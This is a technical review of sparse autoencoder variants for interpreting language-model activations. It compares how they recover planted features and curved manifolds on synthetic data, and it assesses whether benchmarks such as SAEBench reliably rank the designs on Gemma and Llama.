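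In the second test, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE explained that much for nearly every cluster across the settings tried. At one setting, SpaDE's L0 on each cluster almost equalled the cluster's dimension. When ReLU and JumpReLU had a high L0, some of their latents fired on several clusters. This overlap disappeared at lower L0, and SpaDE didn't show it at high or low L0.

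A fixed k wastes latents on small clusters or leaves too few for large ones, but it doesn't have to exceed a cluster's dimension to explain 80% of the variance. If the latents point both ways along perpendicular axes, and the SAE uses the axes on which each input is largest, a k of about a third of the dimension would be enough for a round cluster with many dimensions. The trained TopK SAEs were far from this solution, so part of their failure came from training. BatchTopK might avoid the problem of a fixed k altogether, since it limits only the average number of active latents per input.

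### SpaDE on data that don't match its design

Both tests use data with the properties SpaDE was built for, and both put each input in exactly one cluster. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. Their more realistic tests, on parts of speech in an artificial grammar and on ten classes of images, also gave each input a single label. SpaDE had the most specialised latents in both. The standard generator can activate dozens of features in one input, and I found no test of SpaDE on planted data of that kind.

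*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect trouble with encoders that treat concepts as points, as SpaDE does. Suppose every input is a sum m₁ + m₂, with m₁ from one manifold and m₂ from another, and the two manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces. If the prototypes cover the data well, each one lies within a small distance ε of some such sum. It then has a component in the second manifold's subspace, which no point on the first manifold can cancel, so it can't lie near the first manifold. Its distance from that manifold is at least δ − ε, where δ is the length of the shortest m₂.

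The number of prototypes needed to cover combinations of features also grows quickly. If each of two circles needs 10 points, separate prototypes would take 20 latents, while prototypes for every combination would take 100. With 34 features active at once, there are far too many combinations for each to have its own latent.

The proof assumes that the prototypes lie on the data, and SpaDE could avoid the problem if they were placed elsewhere. With exactly two features active, prototypes at 2m₁ and 2m₂ would reconstruct the input as their average and represent the two features separately. But SpaDE's penalty favours prototypes close to the data, and the factor of 2 would be wrong for an input with three active features. The result gives good reason to expect SpaDE to do badly on such data, but doesn't prove that it must.

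The only evidence found from outside SpaDE's own paper supports the same conclusion. Bhalla and colleagues report that SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance in activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, while five types of SAE based on directions each explained at least 84%. Poor tuning could have contributed to the gap, and explained variance doesn't measure recovery. Still, SpaDE's advantage has so far appeared only on data where each input has one label.

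ReLU's weakness may also matter less when features are added together. The near-perfect classifiers showed that hyperplanes separate SynthSAEBench's common features. We can't determine from either dataset whether hyperplanes separate most features in language models.

### Several curved features in one input

Bhalla and colleagues also ran the only synthetic test here in which several curved features appear together. They planted 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each input is the sum of one random point from each of four manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They rescaled every manifold to the same average size so that none dominated the loss. As a result, the six circles differ only in the plane they occupy. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million inputs, using nine values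 of k from 3 to 25.

The MCC doesn't apply to curved features, so the team tested whether a small, fixed group of latents could represent each manifold. A circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace, so they picked the two latents whose decoder directions fitted it best, set all the others to zero, and measured how much of the circle's contribution remained. For other manifolds, they picked as many latents as the manifold's subspace has dimensions.

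This capture score was highest near k = 4. At the lowest k, unrelated manifolds shared latents. At high k, many redundant latents fired for each point, and no compact group represented the whole manifold, a condition the paper calls dilution.

The peak at k = 4 is weak evidence for a best budget, because k = 3 was the only smaller value tested. It is also surprisingly low, because the subspaces average about 2.6 dimensions. Representing four manifolds fully should therefore take about 10 active latents, but k = 4 allows only one per manifold. The score may favour a small k, because it counts only a few latents per manifold and a small k concentrates the activity in fewer latents.

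Another measure in the same paper supports a larger k. The team recorded which latents were on for each input and fitted an Ising model, a model from physics that gives each pair of latents a coupling. After accounting for all the other latents, the coupling is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Groups of strongly coupled latents matched the planted manifolds most cleanly at k between about 8 and 16, which fits the estimate of 10. The best k therefore depends on whether a researcher wants a few latents to represent each manifold or to find the whole group afterwards.

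The couplings are also more useful here than the similarity between decoder directions. Two latents that span a circle's plane can be perpendicular, so a search for similar directions would fail to group them.

The standard behind the capture score is slightly too strict. Every circle in this data is centred on zero and so contains opposite points, which means that reaching all of its points takes at least three latents with positive outputs, rather than two. The data are also easier than they may appear. The paper's definition of superposition requires the manifolds' subspaces to have more dimensions in total than the activation space. If a line segment takes one dimension, the 48 subspaces have 126 in total, just under the 128 available, so the data don't meet that definition. The subspaces still overlap because the team placed them at random.

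### How an SAE spends extra width

With ordinary features, a wider SAE should find more of them, starting with the most common. A manifold complicates this because a wider SAE can also use its extra latents to cover the manifold more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, study this choice. They assume that the features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature, so the total loss is

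Σᵢ pᵢ ℓᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often feature i fires, nᵢ is its number of latents, and ℓᵢ is the loss on that feature. An ordinary feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. On a manifold, the loss may keep falling slowly as the SAE adds latents.

Two pairs of opposite latents can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1, with an average L1 norm of 4/π (about 1.27). If each point had a latent pointing at it, the norm would be 1. An L1 penalty therefore rewards covering the circle with many latents, called tiling, just as it rewards a merged latent for a parent and child. Michaud and colleagues found that trained ReLU SAEs tiled circles this way, with room for dozens of latents on one circle. Hollow spheres in higher dimensions had room for at least 10,000.

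Suppose the i-th most common feature fires at a rate proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width L. If β is smaller, it grows only as

L^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE ten times as wide would find only about five times as many features. Even a single manifold can waste many latents. In a numerical simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

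This waste depends on the shape of the manifold. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss for both ReLU and JumpReLU stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Since features in real models probably vary in strength too, they consider this result the strongest argument against the problem occurring in practice.

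The half-space picture from *Projecting Assumptions* probably explains this. A hyperplane can cut a narrow arc from a circle of fixed radius. But a latent that covers 26 degrees to either side at radius 1 covers 63 degrees to either side at radius 2 and doesn't fire at all at radius 0.5, so it can't serve as a narrow tile at every radius. A TopK latent's wedge covers the same angles at any radius, so TopK might keep tiling where ReLU and JumpReLU stopped. If so, ReLU and JumpReLU would have an advantage in finding rare features, but Michaud and colleagues didn't test TopK.

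They also leave open whether SAEs for language models waste width in this way. They measured how quickly firing rates decline from common to rare latents in two such SAEs, found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and took these to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their definition the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative and mean that the SAEs do not waste width in this way. Neither reading is reliable, because absorption and tiling would both distort the latents' firing rates.

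### Curvature has not had a full sweep

No study found so far compares several SAE variants while gradually increasing the generator's nonlinearity. Researchers have instead tested the effect of nonlinearity in a few contrasting cases.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) come closest to a sweep in *The Geometric Wall*, but they tested only TopK SAEs. They generated 150 manifolds in 128 dimensions, varying intrinsic dimension (from 4 to 16) and curvature independently, and trained SAEs with k = 32 and between 256 and 4,096 latents. Among manifolds with an intrinsic dimension of at least seven, dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature alone for 9%. For the error that remained at the largest width, curvature accounted for 51% of the variation and dimension for 23%.

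The SAEs reconstructed the thirteen flat control manifolds almost perfectly, as expected when k exceeds the dimension. Any set of active latents spans only a flat piece of space, and a curved manifold bends away from that piece in proportion to its curvature and the square of the distance. More latents allow smaller pieces, but Zaher and colleagues found that the error falls slowly. They measured only reconstruction, so the experiment doesn't show which latents the SAEs learned or whether another variant would have done better.

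Lu and colleagues do compare several methods, but on only two datasets. One has three flat subspaces in 40 dimensions. The other has four curved manifolds in 100 dimensions, made by passing random noise through different neural networks. Each input lies on one subspace or manifold, and a method does well if it uses as many latents there as the subspace or manifold has dimensions:

| Method | Flat subspaces (true dimensions 4, 4, 4) | Curved manifolds (true dimensions 5, 5, 10, 10) |
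|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 8, 8, 8 | 15, 28, 39, 31 |
| TopK | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| Variational autoencoder | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |

VAEase, the team's own method, combines an SAE with a variational autoencoder, which adds a learned amount of random noise to each latent. In an ordinary variational autoencoder, a latent that isn't needed for an input carries pure noise, so the decoder learns to ignore it for all inputs. VAEase multiplies each latent by 1 − σ, where σ is its noise level. An unneeded latent then contributes almost nothing to that input's reconstruction, but the decoder can still use it for other inputs.

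VAEase came closest to the true dimensions on both datasets. Among the three SAEs, TopK used about twice the true number of latents on both, while the L1 SAE used 2.4 times the true number on the first dataset and 3.8 times on the curved one. This is weak evidence that TopK handles curved data better, because the team had set its k to the largest true dimension and the two datasets also differ in the number of manifolds, their dimensions and the size of the space. On the curved data, all the methods had decoders with several layers, so their latents had no single decoder direction, unlike those of a standard SAE.

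A proper sweep could start from the standard generator and bend each feature a little at a time. Each planted direction dᵢ would get a perpendicular partner eᵢ, and the input would be

x = Σᵢ zᵢmᵢ(cos φᵢ · dᵢ + sin φᵢ · eᵢ)

with the angle φᵢ drawn evenly between −Φ and Φ each time the feature fires. Setting Φ to 0 gives straight features, and setting it to 180 degrees gives full circles. At 30 degrees, one latent along dᵢ could still capture about 91% of the feature's variation around zero, and at 90 degrees only half. Firing rates, magnitudes and the number of features would stay fixed, so researchers could see at what bend each variant starts to split features among several latents, and whether the ranking changes there.

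## Whether the same rankings appear on language models

Planted data may not closely resemble a language model's activations, so it matters whether the variants rank in the same order on both. For every measure except reconstruction, researchers have to compare the ranking on planted data with one from a substitute test on real activations, and agreement between the two is only as informative as the substitute test is reliable.

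### Seven designs on real activations

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. The team scored them on eight tests, one of which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's copy replaces the original activation. If H is the model's prediction error with the copy, H₁ its normal error, and H₀ its error when zeros replace the activation, the score is

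(H − H₀) / (H₁ − H₀)

A perfect copy scores 1. On Gemma, at an L0 below 100, the order from best to worst was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal (a variant of the L1 design) and ReLU (the standard L1 SAE). At an L0 between 100 and 500, most designs were about equal, but p-anneal and ReLU were still behind.

Six of the other tests matter here:

- **Sparse probing** picks the one latent, or the few, that best separate texts with some label from texts without it, and measures how accurately they predict the label.
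- **Absorption** measures how often the latents for "starts with S", say, fail on words that start with S while other latents make up for them.
- **RAVEL** copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still thinks Parisians speak French.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender when predicting profession. It deletes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much the classifier improves.
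- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** deletes the latents most important for recognising one class and checks that the classifiers for other classes still work.
- **Automated interpretability** asks one language model to describe a latent and another to predict from the description where it fires.

On Gemma, at an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka did best on the first five of these, leading by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. As the SAEs got wider, absorption worsened in every other design but only slightly in Matryoshka, and Matryoshka's SCR generally rose while most others fell.

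This looks much like SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka had the best F1 and MCC but mediocre reconstruction. But on Pythia-160M, Matryoshka had no advantage on SCR, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to small models representing the tested concepts weakly. On Gemma, its lead often disappeared above an L0 of 200. *Sparse but Wrong* put the correct L0 for this layer at 200 to 250, so Matryoshka's lead may be largest where every SAE has too few active latents. On SynthSAEBench, however, Matryoshka struggled at low L0, and the other designs' F1 kept falling as L0 rose past the true value.

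Surprisingly, ReLU did best of all at probing with a single latent when it had 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. Its F1 on SynthSAEBench was among the lowest, but the tests there stopped at an L0 of 45, not far above the true value of 34.

### Matching Pursuit on Gemma

SAEBench did not include Matching Pursuit. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) compared it with BatchTopK and Matryoshka on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 32,000 latents and L0 values of about 85 and 265. Matching Pursuit reconstructed best and Matryoshka worst. On more than 140 probing datasets, every Matching Pursuit SAE did clearly worse than the others, whether the probes used one latent or 16. Matching Pursuit also showed more feature absorption than BatchTopK, although its inventors had proposed it to handle hierarchy. As on SynthSAEBench, none of its latents died.

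Chanin calls this "not a rigorous analysis". It covers only a few SAEs, partly because Matching Pursuit is slow. Each step takes as much computation as encoding an input once with an ordinary SAE. The slower versions took about a day to train, compared with two hours for BatchTopK.

The rankings on the two kinds of data compare as follows:

| On SynthSAEBench | On Gemma 2 2B | Same measure? |
|---|---|---|
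| Matching Pursuit reconstructs best | Agrees | Yes |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU reconstruct better than Matryoshka, and L1 comes last | Agrees at an L0 below 100 | Nearly |
| Matching Pursuit has the lowest F1 | It has the lowest probing accuracy of three designs | No |
| Matryoshka has the highest F1 and MCC | It leads five of eight tests at an L0 of 40 to 200 | No |
| TopK explains ten points more variance than BatchTopK at k = 20 | BatchTopK reconstructs slightly better than TopK | Nearly |

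The last row, from the SynthSAEBench runs by Korznikov and colleagues, shows the clearest disagreement. This supports the suspicion that their BatchTopK SAEs had trained badly on the synthetic data. On language models, the same team found only about 0.1% of latents dead in fully trained SAEs, though at a much higher L0 of 160.

The rankings agree on the same or nearly the same measure only in the rows about reconstruction. Good reconstruction is weak evidence of good features, so the agreement in the third and fourth rows matters most, but it depends on whether the SAEBench tests measure what F1 and MCC measure.

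### Checking the tests against known quality

David Chanin audits these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, using 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench (five variants at seven L0 values each) whose MCC and F1 are known. Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, so little of this evidence is independent. Chanin built planted versions of three tests. A probing task, for example, might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is firing, or whether either of two features is. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real text, so Chanin could not check them this way.

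A good test should rank the 35 SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC or F1. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

| Test | With MCC | With F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for one feature, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing for one feature, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing for combinations of features, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| SCR, deleting 10 latents | 0.65 | 0.41 |
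| SCR, deleting 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, deleting 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, deleting 500 latents | 0.60 | −0.49 |

Probing does best, although its scores saturate near the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP is close to useless at its usual setting of 10 latents.

At 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than the perfect oracle, an artificial SAE with the exact directions and activations of the 4,096 most common features. Without the oracle in the comparison, SCR looks acceptable at this setting. Karvonen and colleagues based their main SCR results on deleting 20 latents, where the correlation with MCC is still positive, so those results have some value. But SCR can't establish which design is closest to perfect if flawed SAEs can outscore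 a perfect one.

Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when the generator's settings changed. Each figure comes from five trained SAEs, and rank correlations among five items vary so much by chance that the difference may mean little. In the main table, L0 varies along with the design. A test could score well there by tracking the effects of L0, or by separating the poor L1 SAEs from the rest, without being able to rank the better designs at a matched L0.

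### Noise, and tests that ignore the decoder

The rest of the audit uses real language models. Chanin ran each test five times on one fixed SAE, changing only the random seed. If the scores have standard deviation s, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.9s for the gap to be statistically reliable. This threshold is 0.035 for SAEBench's original probing test with one latent, and 0.004 for sae-probes, a newer version that uses 113 datasets instead of five. For TPP with 10 latents, the threshold is about 0.04, which is larger than the SAE's score of 0.025.

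These figures leave out differences between training runs. To include them, Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka designs from three seeds each. On nine of the 34 scores, including the original one-latent probing test and SCR with 10 latents, a different design scored best for each seed. Only the reconstruction measures, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL's main score reliably distinguished the four designs. Larger differences are easier to detect, and the tests agreed much better when Chanin compared BatchTopK with Matryoshka at two values of k.

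SCR and TPP also fell during training at some settings. Some of this decline could be real, although Chanin treats it as proof that the tests are faulty because an SAE should improve as it trains. In the five-feature toy data, an SAE with too low an L0 started at the correct solution and got worse with training. The SAEs in this part of the audit, with k = 50 or 100, were also well below the estimated correct L0 for their layer. With 10 latents, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs but for neither Matryoshka SAE, as one would expect if BatchTopK gradually learned to absorb more. The oracle's poor score is stronger evidence against SCR than the decline during training.

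As a further control, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a good SAE for Gemma, so that every latent still fired on the right inputs but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. Accuracy on the original probing test went from 0.858 to 0.857 and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790, because neither test uses the decoder. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero.

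The most reliable test, sae-probes, can't detect wrong directions, and two of the three tests that can are unreliable. The third, RAVEL, has little noise and its scores depend on the decoder, but nobody has checked it against planted features.

Matryoshka's five wins out of eight are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. Two of them are on SCR and TPP, tests that Chanin recommends avoiding. A third is on probing, where Karvonen and colleagues found that all the designs scored within a narrow range. The win on RAVEL is better evidence. The win on absorption is probably the best evidence because the gap is so large, though the audit did not cover that test and Matryoshka was built to do well on it.

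Matching Pursuit's poor result has firmer support because it comes from many probing datasets and is the same at both L0 values, and because probing tracks MCC fairly well on planted data. The close results for BatchTopK and JumpReLU are weaker evidence, since noisy tests would make two designs look similar even if one were somewhat better.

The audit trusts probing partly because it tracks MCC on SynthSAEBench, so using probing on Gemma to argue that SynthSAEBench resembles a language model partly assumes the conclusion. The noise measurements and the shuffled decoder don't have this problem because they come from real activations.

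### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested the tests in another way, by preventing SAEs from learning properly and seeing how much their scores fell. They trained BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B, with 32 latents for every dimension, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- The **frozen decoder** keeps its random initial directions, and only the encoder learns.
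- The **soft-frozen decoder** can move each direction, but the cosine with its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- The **frozen encoder** keeps its random weights, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The headline scores are close. The restricted SAEs reached 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts with RAVEL. But these figures take the best restricted version for each test. The results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, at an L0 of 160, show how they differ:

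| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

"Match", the word Korznikov and colleagues use, is too strong, because no single version that isn't fully trained keeps up with the fully trained SAE on every measure. Across all layers and designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three seeds each.

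The shuffled-decoder result also changes how to read the interpretability and probing scores. Those tests don't use the decoder, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can do well on them just because its encoder learned normally. The frozen encoder is the fairer control, and it did worse, with a probing accuracy of 0.64 rather than 0.72 and only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on interpretability. An accuracy of 0.64 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but with over 70,000 random latents to choose from, one will often correlate with a label by chance.

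The tie on editing is harder to dismiss, at least on layer 12, because RAVEL does depend on the decoder. But a soft-frozen direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can still turn until its cosine with that feature is 0.6, which is too low to count as recovery in any of the planted experiments. RAVEL also learns which latents to swap, so it may be able to combine many poor directions into one good edit. The tie means much less on the other two layers, where fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing one fact with success at preserving others.

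On layer 12, the fully trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs differed by 0.02 on probing, and replacing BatchTopK's learned directions with random ones lowered its score by only 0.03. A gap of that size between two variants is no reason to believe that one has found more of the model's features. Reconstruction scores are similarly weak evidence, since the newer designs with soft-frozen decoders explained about as much variance as a fully trained ReLU SAE.

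Korznikov and colleagues got similar results when they applied the same restrictions to TopK, but they did not test Matryoshka or Matching Pursuit, or measure absorption. They describe their work as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not "a verdict against SAEs".

### Whether matching known results shows transfer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on SynthSAEBench carry over to language models because the benchmark reproduces five known patterns. Matryoshka does well despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit reconstructs well but does poorly otherwise. BatchTopK and JumpReLU are nearly equal. Supervised classifiers detect features better than SAEs do. A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.

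Researchers knew all five patterns before the benchmark existed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included hierarchy and correlation in the generator because earlier work had found that SAEs struggle with them, and they acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, degree of overlap or amount of hierarchy for a language model. Because they had so much freedom in choosing these settings, matching five known results is weaker evidence than predicting one new result would be. This is true even though there is no sign that they adjusted the settings until the patterns appeared.

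Some of the patterns would also appear on almost any data. A detector that fires more often will usually catch more true cases and raise more false alarms. Classifiers trained on the right labels should beat an SAE trained without them. BatchTopK and JumpReLU are similar enough that they should score about the same. Matryoshka's success is more informative, but two thirds of the planted features belong to trees, the structure it was designed for.

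Matching Pursuit is the best test case of the five. Its inventors expected it to handle hierarchy well, so a generator with a lot of hierarchy might have favoured it, but it had the lowest F1. However, Vafaii and colleagues showed with full-width SAEs that its low rank depended on the SAEs being narrow. The result on Gemma therefore fits SynthSAEBench only if we assume that SAEs for language models have far fewer latents than there are features.

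*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* comes closest to testing a prediction made in advance. Claude's changes raised scores on SynthSAEBench before any were tried on a language model. One of them, an extra refinement step in the encoder, seemed to break SAEs on language models at the strength that worked on planted data. At lower strengths, its effect was too small to distinguish from noise. The other changes have not yet been tested on language models. The post's author still thinks some of them are real improvements, but estimates that testing a single change properly can cost more than $1,000 in computing.

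Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that a design that fails in this best case is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument doesn't require the generator to be realistic. They add that SAEs can't be failing on language models simply because the models store features other than as directions, since SAEs also fail on planted data where the features are directions.

This is a good argument for taking the failures seriously. It shows that SAEs have problems that curved features don't explain, although curved features could add to them in a real model. But the data are a best case only in that every feature is a single direction. Overlap is high, about what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would expect from a billion features in Gemma 2 2B. The hierarchy and the shortage of latents may also be more severe than in practice. A design that suffers mainly from one of these conditions could do better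 on a language model. The argument also concerns whether a design works at all, so it gives no reason to expect two imperfect designs to rank in the same order on both kinds of data.

If Matching Pursuit does badly on Gemma because its SAEs are too narrow, its deficit on sae-probes should shrink as the number of latents grows. Chanin tried only one width, so those results can't test this prediction. The version of Matching Pursuit with a fixed number of steps trained more than three times as fast as the others and reconstructed slightly better, so comparing several widths, with several training seeds at each, should be practical.
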